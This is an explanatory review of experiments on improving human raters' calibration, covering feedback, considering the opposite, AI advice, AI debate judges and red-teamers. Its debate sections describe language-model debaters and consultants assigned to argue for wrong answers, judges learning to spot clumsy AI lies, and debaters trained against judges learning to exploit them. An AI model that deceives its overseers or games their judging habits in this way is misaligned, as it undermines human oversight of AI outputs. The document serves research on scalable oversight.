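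The researchers then divided the students at random. Some received a graph of their own calibration and spent a few minutes discussing it with an experimenter, who particularly warned them against unjustified extreme probabilities. Others attended a half-hour lecture on the typical features of each period and took a quiz on 20 of the slides. The rest worked on an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides.

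The table shows students' average confidence and accuracy before and after training. Confidence is the probability they gave to the period they thought more likely, calculated by adding the reported overconfidence to their accuracy.

| Training | Slides | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph of own calibration | Hard | 75% → 69% | 56% → 58% |
| Graph of own calibration | Easy | 77% → 72% | 73% → 75% |
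| Art history lecture | Hard | 75% → 90% | 57% → 71% |
| Art history lecture | Easy | 78% → 92% | 74% → 81% |
| None | Hard | 77% → 77% | 58% → 60% |
| None | Easy | 80% → 82% | 75% → 79% |

Students who saw their own calibration became less confident but hardly more accurate. On the hard slides, their overconfidence fell by about eight percentage points, compared with two for students who had no training. That difference was barely statistically significant, and the difference on the easy slides was not significant. This is modest evidence from a small experiment, but it agrees with the earlier studies.

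The graph and the discussion worked by making students avoid certainty. In the other two groups, the most common answers were 0% and 100%, which were also generally the worst calibrated. Students who had seen their calibration rarely gave those answers and mostly stayed between 30% and 70%. The experimenter had also advised them to avoid extremes, so it is unclear whether they learned more from the graph or the advice. If advice alone were enough, a developer could give it to every rater without scoring any of their judgments.

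Students who attended the lecture became more accurate, and their discrimination improved on both sets of slides. Their confidence also rose. On the hard slides it rose about as much as their accuracy did, so they were as overconfident as before. On the easy slides it rose much more than their accuracy did, and their overconfidence grew from four percentage points to eleven. Stone and Opel suspect that the lecture presented the features of each period as firmer rules than they were. The students knew they had learned something but had no way to check how much, and they overestimated it.

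Written guidelines and explanations of errors are also lessons about the task, so they too may raise raters' confidence more than their accuracy. In Clark and colleagues' experiment on detecting AI text, three explained examples increased people's certainty much more than their accuracy. A developer who trains raters with explanations should therefore also show them a tally of their right and wrong judgments, or at least measure whether the training has made them overconfident.

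### Considering the opposite, betting and feedback

Tallying a rater's accuracy requires items with known answers, which are not always available. Ma and colleagues compared calibration feedback with two techniques that don't need correct answers. Their 241 participants, recruited online, read eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and years of education, and guessed whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Everyone made 10 guesses without help and later made 20 more, which the researchers used to compare the groups.

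One group was asked to consider the opposite by writing down, before stating their confidence, which facts pointed to the other answer and the most likely reason they might be wrong. The idea goes back to work such as *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), in which Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suspected that people are overconfident partly because they look for evidence that supports their chosen answer and disregard the rest.

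Another group could bet up to 10 coins on each guess. A third group practised on 20 extra profiles with calibration feedback, then received no feedback during the main task. The control group only guessed and stated their confidence.

Considering the opposite and calibration feedback both led to a lower expected calibration error than in the control group, but betting did not. Ma and colleagues suggest that the coins may not have been worth enough, and the largest possible bet was worth only five cents. The bets were also a poor test of the idea. A correct guess won as many coins as a wrong one lost, so anyone who thought they were more likely to be right than wrong would do best on average by betting the maximum, whether they were 60% or 90% confident.

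People were poor judges of their own calibration. The control group had the worst calibration of the four groups, yet its members rated their confidence as more appropriate than people who had considered the opposite or received feedback rated theirs. Participants found considering the opposite more complex and mentally demanding than the other methods. Feedback took extra time but did not make the task feel harder.

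The feedback group may have become less overconfident partly by learning about incomes. Before the main task, they had seen 20 more profiles than anyone else, along with the correct answers, and people who become more accurate without becoming more confident will be less overconfident. Practice isn't the only possible explanation for their gain in accuracy, since the groups that bet or considered the opposite also became more accurate than the control group without seeing any extra answers. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the calibration summary from that of the 20 marked profiles. That would require another group that saw the same profiles and answers but no summary.

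### What happens when people also get advice from an AI

Raters increasingly have AI assistance, and their self-confidence affects when they accept it. *Over-reliance* means following an AI's advice when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. In a preliminary study of 94 people, Ma and colleagues found that people with worse calibration tended to do both more often. Expected calibration error had a correlation of 0.40 with under-reliance and 0.34 with over-reliance.

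They then tested calibration feedback on another 117 people, again using income guesses. About half practised on profiles with this feedback, while the others went straight to the main task after a short demonstration. On each profile, participants made a guess and stated their confidence, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then made a final decision. The AI was right 75% of the time.

People who had received feedback were better calibrated. When they disagreed with the AI, they were more likely to go with whichever answer was held more confidently, which is sensible if both are well calibrated. They under-relied on the AI less, and their final answers were more accurate. Their over-reliance was not significantly lower, but this was harder to measure because the AI was wrong on only 5 of the 20 profiles.

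The feedback improved people's final decisions, but the fall in under-reliance is only weak evidence that it taught them to use advice better. Ma and colleagues counted every wrong final answer as under-reliance if the AI had been right, and divided by the number of times the AI was right. Someone whose first guesses improve will therefore score lower, even if they treat advice exactly as before. People who had received feedback were right 78% of the time before seeing any advice, which was more often than people without feedback and slightly more often than the AI. The researchers also used a stricter measure, which counts only the profiles on which a person's first guess differed from the AI's answer. On that measure, the two groups did not differ significantly.

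On profiles where the AI was either confident and wrong or hesitant and right, people who had learned from feedback to side with the more confident party made more errors than people without feedback.

Even a well-calibrated AI will often be misleading in this sense. The researchers chose 10 profiles on which the AI's average confidence was 60%, and it was right on six of them. On the other 10, its average confidence was 90%, and it was right on nine. If low confidence means anything below 75%, the AI was right with low confidence six times and wrong with high confidence once, so its confidence was misleading on 7 of the 20 profiles. In most of these cases, a confident person would overrule a low-confidence answer that was right.

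Ma and colleagues expect the benefits to outweigh the harm when the AI is well calibrated, because misleading cases are then in the minority. They advise designers to check the AI's calibration before trying to improve people's. This advice matters more for an assistant that sounds equally sure of everything, because a rater who had learned to defer to confidence would defer to the assistant even when it was wrong.

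### Learning caution from an AI

The blood-cell experiment in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, by Phillip Hegeman and colleagues, tested a way to improve people's calibration without telling them how well calibrated they were. Its 300 novices first studied 40 labelled examples. They then gave the probability that each of 100 cells was a blast, or immature cell, and saw the correct answer after every judgement. For the next 100 cells, they saw an AI's prediction instead. Finally, they judged 180 cells with no feedback and no AI.

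The AI was an image classifier that was right about 94% of the time, and participants knew this. The researchers divided people into three groups and showed each group the same AI's predictions in a different form. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too close to 50% for such an accurate system. Its developers had trained it on human annotators' probabilities, so its own reflected roughly human levels of doubt. Another group saw probabilities corrected to match the AI's real accuracy. For more than 80% of the cells, these were at most 10% or at least 90%. The last group saw only a verdict, "blast" or "non-blast".

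Hegeman and colleagues measured overconfidence with a model that compares stated probabilities with how often they turn out to be right. If $x$ is the stated probability that a cell is a blast and $P$ is the actual share of blasts among cells given that probability, the model assumes that

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\alpha\ln\frac{x}{1-x}+\beta$$

The intercept $\beta$ shows whether someone's probabilities are generally too low or too high, and the slope $\alpha$ shows whether they are too extreme, meaning too close to 0% or 100%. Perfect calibration is a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme, and a slope of 0 means they carry no information.

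Over the 100 judgements that were followed by the correct answer, the average slope was between 0.28 and 0.29 in all three groups. If the intercept is ignored, a slope of 0.29 means that when people said 90%, the cell was a blast about 65% of the time. So people's estimates were still far too extreme, even with feedback after every judgement.

In the final test, the slope had risen to 0.55 among people who had seen the cautious probabilities. When they said they were 90% sure, they were now right about 77% of the time, so they were still overconfident, but much less than before. Their expected calibration error fell from about 0.21 to 0.16. People who had seen the corrected, more certain probabilities did not improve. Among those who had seen only verdicts, the slope rose slightly, but calibration error did not fall.

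The better-calibrated display didn't help because its near-certainty suited an AI that is right 94% of the time, not a novice who is right 70% of the time. The cautious display happened to show a level of doubt that suited the novices. The more accurate an AI is, the closer showing its well-calibrated probabilities comes to giving the right answer, which is outcome feedback again.

People seem to have copied that general level of doubt without learning which cells warranted it. To check, Hegeman and colleagues used the model to correct each person's probabilities from before and after they saw the AI, which removes any uniform change in confidence. If people had learned to doubt the difficult cells more than the others, their corrected probabilities should have become more informative. They improved only slightly, and no more in the group with the cautious display than in the group that saw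 only verdicts. This comparison was exploratory, but measures of accuracy and discrimination also showed no clear advantage for the cautious display.

In the art history experiment, the students who saw their own calibration similarly gave up extreme probabilities but got no better at telling the periods apart. This kind of change brings a rater's stated confidence closer to their actual accuracy, but developers could get much the same result by recalibrating the stated confidence themselves, without training anyone.

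Copying an AI's confidence can also make people's calibration worse. Hegeman and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people's confidence drifted towards the average confidence of an AI they worked with, which worsened the calibration of the majority who were already overconfident. A cautious display could equally harm raters who are too hesitant. To choose the right amount of caution, a developer must first find out how overconfident the raters are, which still requires scored items. Hegeman and colleagues add that anyone who alters an AI's probabilities to teach people should disclose it.

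This experiment cannot isolate the effect of outcome feedback, because every group received it. If the 100 corrections had steadily improved calibration, people should have been better calibrated in the final test than they were on average while receiving corrections. The groups that saw verdicts or near-certain probabilities were not, but the confident predictions they saw during those 100 trials might have undone some progress. People also had little financial reason to care about calibration. The only bonus was $4, and the chance of winning it depended on the Brier score in the final test, so the successful group's improvement was worth about eight cents per person.

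### Why the Czech trial looked different

In the Czech trial, outcome feedback alone stopped people from being less accurate the more confident they were. This appears to contradict much of the evidence above, but Milička and colleagues measured confidence on a scale from 1 to 7, and a 5 on that scale doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right. Their results can therefore show resolution (whether confidence rises and falls with accuracy) but not calibration. Baranski and Petrusic also found, in 1994, that resolution improved after outcome feedback.

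Feedback didn't make the Czech readers less confident either. Average confidence was almost the same with feedback as without it, but accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher, so any overconfidence shrank because accuracy rose.

An older experiment that Stone and Opel describe produced the same effect. In 1977, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff let some people study samples of European and American handwriting before trying to tell the two apart. These people were right 71% of the time, compared with 51% for those who had not studied the samples, and they were also better calibrated. But the training had made the questions easier, and people tend to be less overconfident on easy questions than on hard ones, so Lichtenstein and Fischhoff did not conclude that the trained people had become better at judging their own confidence.

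The Czech readers also had an unusually large mistake to correct. Many associated smooth writing with human authors, so the smoother an AI text was, the surer they could feel that a human had written it. Feedback weakened that belief and so removed a source of confident errors. The blood-cell novices made no comparable discovery, and their accuracy rose far too little to justify their initial confidence.

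Outcome feedback can therefore reduce confident errors when they come from a false belief that a few corrections expose. People who already understand the task about as well as they ever will, but are overconfident, seem to need a tally, a warning or a more cautious example. Nobody has directly compared these approaches for detecting AI text. A trial would need readers to state probabilities instead of choosing points on a scale. Some readers would see only the correct answers, while others would also see their own calibration.

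## Has feedback been shown to improve debate judges or red-teamers?

The main studies of AI debate don't show whether feedback improves judges, because none of them randomly assigned which judges got feedback. In one study, every judge saw the correct answer after every debate, and they did well. In another, judges did about as well with no feedback after their initial training.

Red-teamers get a kind of feedback on every attempt, because they see the model's response. But they still have to judge for themselves whether it was harmful, and they learn very little about the problems they haven't found.

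### How debate and consultancy work

Michael and colleagues tested whether a judge can get the truth from experts who may be lying. They needed questions that the experts, who acted as debaters, could answer and the judge couldn't, so they used hard reading-comprehension questions about old science-fiction stories that only the debaters had read. Each question had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. General knowledge was almost no help with invented stories, and in 91% of debates the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

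Each debater defended one answer. They wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, then took turns replying. Each turn was limited to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so debaters could quote selectively but couldn't present invented passages as real. After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge could also ask questions.

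In *consultancy*, the comparison condition, the judge talks to a single expert, the consultant, who argues for the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. The judge doesn't know which. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge gets a similar amount to read. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of RLHF, where a person also has to evaluate a single source they may be unable to check. A dishonest consultant can leave out the passage that reveals the correct answer, but a dishonest debater has an opponent who can quote it.

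### A study in which every judge got feedback

Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. In some sessions, OpenAI's GPT-4 took the place of the human debaters or consultant. Each judge received a score:

$$S=\log_2 p-0.05t$$

Here $p$ is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and $t$ is the number of times they chose to continue. The best possible score is 0, and a judge who says 50% without hearing any arguments scores −1. Leaving out the penalty for continuing, a judge who says 90% scores −0.15 if right and −3.32 if wrong. At 99%, the scores are −0.01 and −6.64. Like the Brier score, this rule rewards judges for stating what they really believe, but it penalizes confident errors much more severely than the Brier score does.

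The penalty for continuing was small. For a judge who is 90% sure, another round offsets the penalty if it justifies raising their confidence to 92%.

Judges saw the correct answer after each session, competed on a leaderboard, and had a chart of what they would score if each answer turned out to be correct. They also filled in a form that asked why they had been right or wrong, and the group met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong. Michael and colleagues provided this feedback because they wanted to see how debate works among skilled players and could collect only a limited number of debates, not because they were testing the feedback. They note that such feedback might not be available when people use debate to oversee real AI systems.

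| Condition | Sessions | Accuracy | ECE | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 0.17 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 0.17 | −1.16 |

The difference in accuracy between human debate and human consultancy was only just statistically significant. Judges received feedback in both conditions, so this difference is evidence about debate rather than feedback.

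The judges' scores look much worse than their accuracy. In three of the four conditions, the average judge would have scored better by answering 50% at the start and stopping there. The penalty for continuing explains only part of this. Without it, judges of human consultancies averaged about −1.04, although they picked the right answer 74% of the time. Someone with the same accuracy who said 74% every time would have averaged −0.83. The judges were too often confident when they were wrong, even though the scoring penalized this and they saw the correct answer after each judgment.

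### Errors that remained

Judges were overconfident in all four conditions when they gave probabilities above 90%. After human debates, those who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time. Under the scoring rule, a judge who is right 88% of the time loses about 0.05 points per debate by saying 95% instead of 88%, which equals the penalty for one more round. Saying 99% loses about 0.28 points, the penalty for nearly six rounds.

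This doesn't prove that feedback failed, because the judges may have had too little of it. A judge would need about 80 highly confident judgements to tell an 88% success rate from a 95% one, according to the Bayesian calculation used earlier for quiz questions. The average participant judged about 22 sessions, counting all kinds of session and all levels of confidence. Michael and colleagues don't mention giving judges calibration feedback.

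Judges also stopped too early. They got about 24 human debates wrong, and in a quarter of these they had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8%, they changed their minds and ended the debate at once, so neither debater could challenge their new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suspect that the effort of judging another round, as well as the penalty for continuing, discouraged judges.

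Seeing the correct answer might not stop judges from ending debates too early. A judge who stops early and is right gets a good score for less work, and this may happen several times before stopping early leads to a wrong judgment. The error counts cover only the debates that judges got wrong, so they don't show how risky it was to stop early. A rule would fix the problem more directly, and Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round after the opening round or after changing their minds.

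Giving judges feedback could not have prevented some errors. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater did not use important evidence well. Judges missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 38%, and a dishonest debater exploited their mistaken intuitions in 29%. A debate could fall into more than one category.

Michael and colleagues don't report whether their judges improved between February and August 2023. They released the debates, but comparing early and late results wouldn't isolate the effect of feedback, because people joined and left during those months and the researchers added consultancy in June and AI debaters in July. The debaters were also learning. The same people played both roles, so a judge who had just found out how a false argument had fooled them could use a similar one when they next debated. If judges and debaters improved together, accuracy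 might not change.

The judges did develop at least one shared habit. Michael and colleagues told them to work out which answer was correct and did not ask them to punish lies, but judges still usually turned against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie. This probably helped, though a dishonest debater could win by persuading the judge that the honest one had lied. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so we can't tell whether the habit came from feedback or from common sense.

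### Judges who got little or no feedback

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of question but had language models do all the debating. They recruited 30 people, trained them, and kept the 21 who agreed most with other judges and gave the best explanations. They did not select judges for accuracy because they wanted a method that would work without known answers. They gave judges no feedback after the initial training, to limit how much the judges learned during the study.

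These judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies, compared with 60% for people who saw only the questions and answers. So judges can do well without seeing the correct answer after each debate. This doesn't show that feedback is useless, because the studies differed in too many other ways. For example, Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo instead of student debaters and fixed the length at three rounds, partly to prevent the early stopping that Michael and colleagues had seen.

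Khan and colleagues also ran a series of smaller experiments with human judges over the preceding weeks. Judges' accuracy on debates they read without asking questions stayed between 86% and 92% across the experiments with GPT-4 debaters. Practice without feedback therefore brought no large gain, although the researchers kept changing the questions and the debaters' instructions, which could hide a small gain.

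Better judging could not have improved these results much. Khan and colleagues read every debate that a judge got wrong and listed the causes. In 67% of these debates, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. In at most 36%, the judge had missed something, clicked the wrong answer, reasoned badly or followed a false intuition. Judges were wrong in about 12% of all debates, so feedback that eliminated all of those mistakes would have raised accuracy by at most about four percentage points.

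Their judges were also underconfident after debates, unlike the most confident judges in the study by Michael and colleagues. One reason may be that their judges could not report more than 95% confidence. A limit like this prevents the worst errors, those made with near-certainty, but it doesn't teach judges anything.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 judges assessed claims about COVID-19. Half already held mainstream views on the subject and half were sceptical, believing for example that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Each judge gave an initial verdict, exchanged messages with GPT-4o over three rounds, and gave a final verdict with an explanation. The procedure described in the paper does not include showing judges the correct answer.

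Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while accuracy in consultancies went from 61% to 60%. The comparison somewhat favors debate, because everyone did the consultancies first and the researchers then invited back 51 of the judges, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. Practice and selection can't have made these judges much better at assessing the claims unaided, since their initial verdicts were only two percentage points more accurate before the debates than before the consultancies, though they may have become better at questioning an AI.

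Judges in this study were overconfident, especially when they reported confidence above 80%. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, so the judges' stated confidence after consultancies was worse than no information. Part of the problem may be the 0-to-100 scale. Nobody should be less than 50% sure of the answer they pick in a choice between true and false, but the judges may not have read the scale as a probability.

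*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing how judges perform with no experience. Each participant judged a single debate or consultancy, so that one session could not influence the next. The questions were about developments in science and technology, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes, and Claude Opus 4.5 made the arguments. Participants chose between two statements, read the arguments and chose again. The researchers don't describe telling participants the correct answer, and participants had no later session in which to use it.

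Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%. Participants started below half partly because the researchers included many people with a false belief about the general topic. Consultancy barely changed accuracy (51% before, 49% after), but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Feedback would seem most useful in this situation, because someone who feels surer after every consultancy and never learns the answer has no way to find out that the conversations aren't helping.

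| Study | Feedback to judges | Sessions per judge | Accuracy in debate | Accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Correct answer, score, ranking and group reviews | About 22, including AI sessions | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | None after initial training | About 45 in the main test | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | None described | About 7 consultancies, then 9 debates | 70% | 60% |
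| Carro and colleagues | None described | 1 | 58% | 49% |

In all four studies, judges' accuracy was about ten percentage points higher after debates than after consultancies. The tasks are too different to compare accuracies across studies. Michael and colleagues also found no such advantage when GPT-4 argued. But the advantage of debate evidently doesn't depend on giving judges feedback.

### What a trial would have to vary

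A trial of feedback would randomly assign judges to receive it or not, and have them all judge the same debates. Recorded debates would be best, because the debaters could not adapt as the judges improved. Using recordings would reduce accuracy very little, since Khan and colleagues found that judges did equally well whether they questioned the debaters or just read the transcript. But it would not measure any improvement in the questions judges ask.

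One group would receive no feedback, and a second would see the correct answer after each debate. A third would also see the passage that settled the question, so they could tell whether they had overlooked an argument or the honest debater had never made it. A fourth would see the correct answer and receive calibration feedback. Everyone would then judge new debates without feedback, because seeing answers might make people more attentive only while they expect to see them.

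The trial would need about 730 judgements per group in the final stage to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 84% to 89%. Judging took an average of 11 minutes per debate in the study by Rahman and colleagues, so each group would need about 134 hours of judging. The true requirement is higher, because several judgements by the same person provide less information than the same number by different people. The study by Michael and colleagues contained 154 human debates, so it would have been too small to detect a gain of this size even if half the judges had received no feedback.

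### Learning to beat a weak debater

The trial should also vary the debaters, because judges might learn tricks that work only on bad liars, as GPT-4 was in 2023. When GPT-4 acted as a consultant and argued for the wrong answer, judges reached the right answer 87% of the time, compared with 60% when a human did the same. When GPT-4 argued for the right answer, judges were correct only 74% of the time. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges who caught GPT-4 in a clumsy lie could be sure its answer was wrong, while judges who caught no lie might still have doubts.

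According to the notes from their feedback sessions, judges had learned ways to spot dishonesty in GPT-4's arguments. They could ask it to summarise the whole story or discuss the other answer, since its replies often revealed the dishonesty. They could also treat an argument with few or irrelevant quotations as a warning sign.

A more capable model could easily remove some of these signs. Suppose that a dishonest consultant quotes very little in 80% of sessions and an honest one in 20%. A judge who notices a lack of quotations should then be 80% sure that the consultant is lying. If a stronger model quotes very little in 20% of sessions whether it is honest or dishonest, a lack of quotations is no longer evidence of lying. A judge who still relies on it will be 80% sure that the consultant is lying but will be right only half the time.

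Something like this may already have happened to quotations. Khan and colleagues found that weaker debaters used more fabricated quotations, while stronger ones used longer, genuine ones. The same model argued both sides in these debates, so the dishonest debater could quote convincingly too. Of the human judges who answered a survey, 81% said that quotations mostly decided their verdicts. Genuine quotations are still useful, but judges have to consider what they prove instead of counting them.

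Training debaters to win would make the problem worse, because they would tend to pick up whatever features the judge has learned to trust. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on math problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Debaters could learn to exploit human judges too, since their habits may be just as predictable.

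Judges may also learn less from feedback when the debaters are weak. Khan and colleagues had people judge debates between less persuasive models, and accuracy fell. If the honest debater never presents the decisive evidence, a judge may reason well and still get the answer wrong. Seeing the correct answer could then lead the judge to abandon a sound way of judging.

Other lessons from the feedback sessions should stay useful for longer. Judges learned to ask for the text around a quotation, to request passages from parts of the story nobody had mentioned, and to give a consultant the case for the other answer and see how they responded. These techniques don't depend on the liar being clumsy, although a better liar will handle them better.

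Michael and colleagues propose a training programme that takes account of this. Developers would recruit skilled judges, train them in calibration, and give them continuous feedback on debates about many kinds of question. They would use the resulting judgements to train an AI judge, which would then train AI debaters. Human judges would keep checking the AI judge as it moved on to new subjects and as the debaters improved. The proposal relies on feedback making judges better, which their study wasn't designed to test.

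### What red-teamers learn from a model's reply

The evidence on red-teamers is weaker. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* and the study by Wan and colleagues both examined how people judge attacks, but neither compared red-teamers who received feedback with those who didn't. The effect feedback could have depends on what red-teamers are judging: whether an attempt succeeded, how serious the result is, or how many problems remain unfound.

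Whether an attempt succeeded seems the easiest thing for a red-teamer to learn, because the model replies within seconds. If the model keeps refusing, the red-teamer will change approach and may soon get better at drawing out harmful replies. But recognising a harmful reply is a different skill. If red-teamers mark their own attempts, as they did in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, nothing corrects someone who counts a harmless reply as a success or overlooks a harmful one.

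Scores and leaderboards could make this worse. If an organiser ranks red-teamers by how many successes they report, they can raise their rank by marking generously. If software does the marking, they have a reason to look for replies that it counts as harmful, whether or not they are. Wan and colleagues found that automated evaluators could disagree about which of two models was safer, so learning to satisfy one evaluator may not improve a red-teamer's judgement. To train judgement, organisers would have to mark the red-teamer's verdict on a reply separately from the attempt that produced it.

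Feedback on accuracy requires correct verdicts, but the reviewers in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* often disagreed with one another. Suppose a reviewer judges 75% of replies correctly, a red-teamer judges 90% correctly, and their errors are independent. The reviewer would mark the red-teamer wrong on 30% of replies, and three-quarters of those corrections would be mistaken. The majority verdict of three such reviewers would be right 84% of the time, but more than 60% of the corrections would still be mistaken.

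A less accurate red-teamer would gain more. If someone is right 60% of the time, the single reviewer would mark 45% of their verdicts wrong, and two-thirds of those corrections would be right. Organisers could therefore set aside the replies that careful reviewers disagree on and give feedback only on the rest. The red-teamers would learn the clear cases but get no practice on the borderline ones.

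Ratings of how serious a reply is are harder to mark. A red-teamer sees the text but not what someone would do with it. The danger may depend on whether the information is accurate, whether a person could follow it, and whether it is already easy to find. A specialist can check some of this, and showing red-teamers the specialist's rating and reasons would probably help them notice errors outside their own field. Other questions, such as how to weigh an insult against bad medical advice, depend on the developer's policy.

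When a developer decides whether to release a model, the most important judgement is how many problems remain unfound, and the model's replies are least informative about this. A long run of refusals might mean that the model is safe or that the red-teamer keeps trying the same few ideas. Even if attempts were a random sample of what future users will try, 100 failures in a row would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%. Red-teamers don't choose their attempts at random, so they can't be confident that the rate is even that low.

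Organisers could still give feedback on this judgement by having two teams work separately. Suppose one team finds 20 distinct problems, the other finds 15, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team has found 6 of the first team's 20 problems, or 30%. If it has also found 30% of all the problems that exist, there are about $15/0.3=50$, of which the two teams have found 29. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

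Before seeing the second team's list, members of the first team could predict how many new problems it will contain. Comparing their predictions with the actual number would show them whether they tend to stop looking too soon, and doing this over many projects would give them a track record. The estimate of the total number of problems is a less reliable answer to score them against. Both teams will tend to find the obvious problems, which increases the overlap between their lists and makes the estimate too low. A team that learned to match the estimate would still underestimate how much it had missed.

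## Which raters gain the most?

Raters who start badly tend to improve the most, but much of that improvement would happen without feedback, because a bad first score is partly bad luck. The few studies that account for this suggest that gifted people gain at least as much from training as ordinary people, and that AI assistants most help weak performers who know they are weak.

### People who overrate or underrate themselves

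*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether feedback helps people decide when to follow an AI. The 249 participants answered logic questions, such as which of four facts would most strengthen an argument. On each question they chose an answer, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. They did two batches of six questions, and the AI was right on four in each batch. After each batch, they estimated how many of their final answers were right.

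Between the batches, everyone answered four more questions. A randomly chosen half did so as a tutorial, which showed them the correct answer to each question and, if they had got it wrong, explained why that answer was right and theirs was wrong. The other half got no feedback. The AI was wrong on two of the four questions, so the tutorial also revealed the AI's mistakes. The researchers also showed some people in each half which phrases had most influenced the AI, but this made no detectable difference.

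He and colleagues found that, of the people who took the tutorial, 50 had overestimated their first score and 37 had underestimated it. Across both groups, the average gap between estimated and actual scores fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14 after the tutorial, a clearly significant change. But accuracy rose in one group and fell in the other.

| Share of answers | Overrated themselves | p | Underrated themselves | p |
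|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer right, all questions | 46% → 51% | 0.075 | 73% → 55% | <0.001 |
| Final answer right, after first disagreeing with the AI | 27% → 41% | 0.013 | 68% → 44% | <0.001 |
| Switched to the AI's answer when only the AI was right | 24% → 36% | 0.038 | 68% → 45% | 0.006 |
| Kept their own answer when only they were right | 29% → 52% | 0.020 | 72% → 30% | <0.001 |

He and colleagues required a p-value below 0.0125 because they were testing four hypotheses. None of the gains among people who had overrated themselves met that standard, but all the losses in the other group did. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which can detect a change only in the direction shown. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values. When the researchers compared everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who didn't, they found no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.12).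 They suggest that the gains and losses cancelled out.

The paper offers two explanations for the losses. People who learned that they were better than they thought may have felt superior to the AI, or they may have lost faith in it after seeing it make mistakes. Either should have made them follow it less. But when they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer about as often after the tutorial (48% of the time) as before it (47%), only on the wrong questions.

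### Why bad scores improve by themselves

Luck offers a simpler explanation. Suppose a pool of raters averages 70% accuracy, and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Each rater judges 20 scored items. Even if a rater's true accuracy is exactly 70%, their score will vary from one set of 20 to the next with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{20}}\approx 0.102$$

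or about 10 points. Luck therefore spreads the scores twice as widely as skill does. The share of the variation that reflects skill is

$$w=\frac{0.05^2}{0.05^2+0.102^2}\approx 0.19$$

The best guess at a rater's true accuracy is the pool's average plus this share of the distance between the average and the rater's score. For a rater who scored 50%, that is

$$70+0.19\times(50-70)\approx 66$$

A rater who scores 50% on a short test will probably score about 66% on the next one, an apparent gain of 16 points even if the rater has learned nothing. A rater who scores 90% will probably fall to about 74%. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Longer tests reduce it. Someone who scores 50% on 200 items can expect about 56% on the next 200.

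To measure the effect of feedback, a researcher needs to give it to a randomly chosen half of the low scorers and use the other half as a control group. If the first group rose to 72% and the second to 66%, feedback would account for only 6 points of the first group's 22-point gain. With 20 items per rater in the final test, the trial would need about 58 low scorers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that 6-point difference. The rest of the pool can't serve as the control group because their scores will tend to fall.

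The groups in the tutorial experiment were especially prone to this problem. He and colleagues classified people by comparing their estimated score with their actual score on a batch of only six questions, so someone who got lucky on a batch would seem to underrate themselves.

Luck alone could produce the same pattern, including much of the apparent improvement in self-assessment. Suppose everyone has a 57% chance of getting each question right, which is about the average in the experiment, always guesses that they got four right, and learns nothing. Those who seemed to underrate themselves would fall from 86% to 57% accuracy, while those who seemed to overrate themselves would rise from 41% to 57%. The gap between guesses and scores would also shrink, from 1.45 questions to 1.03, because the researchers left out everyone whose first guess was exactly right. The actual effect of luck on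 accuracy was smaller, because real people differ in skill and adjust their guesses.

He and colleagues also found that, among people who had overrated themselves, those whose self-assessment fell most improved most (correlation −0.77), and they attributed 59% of the gain in accuracy to better self-assessment. But they defined self-assessment as the estimated score minus the actual score, so a higher actual score lowers it even if the estimate stays the same.

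The people who took no tutorial did the same two batches and made the same estimates. If, among people who underrated themselves, those without the tutorial fell as far as those who took it, the tutorial didn't cause the drop, but He and colleagues don't report that comparison. Until someone does, developers have little reason to withhold feedback from raters who underrate themselves.

### Weak performers who know it

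Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, largely avoided this problem. They asked 732 people to estimate the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. About two-thirds, chosen at random, saw an AI's prediction on half the photographs. The researchers measured everyone's ability and calibration on the other half. Luck would distort those measurements equally for people with and without the AI, so comparing the two groups removes most of its effect.

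The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone, and it raised average accuracy by about 7 percentage points, from 65.5%. Using a regression, the researchers estimated that people with low ability gained nearly 10 points if they were well calibrated and about 7 if they were poorly calibrated. People with high ability gained about 5 and 3 points, respectively. High and low mean one standard deviation above and below average.

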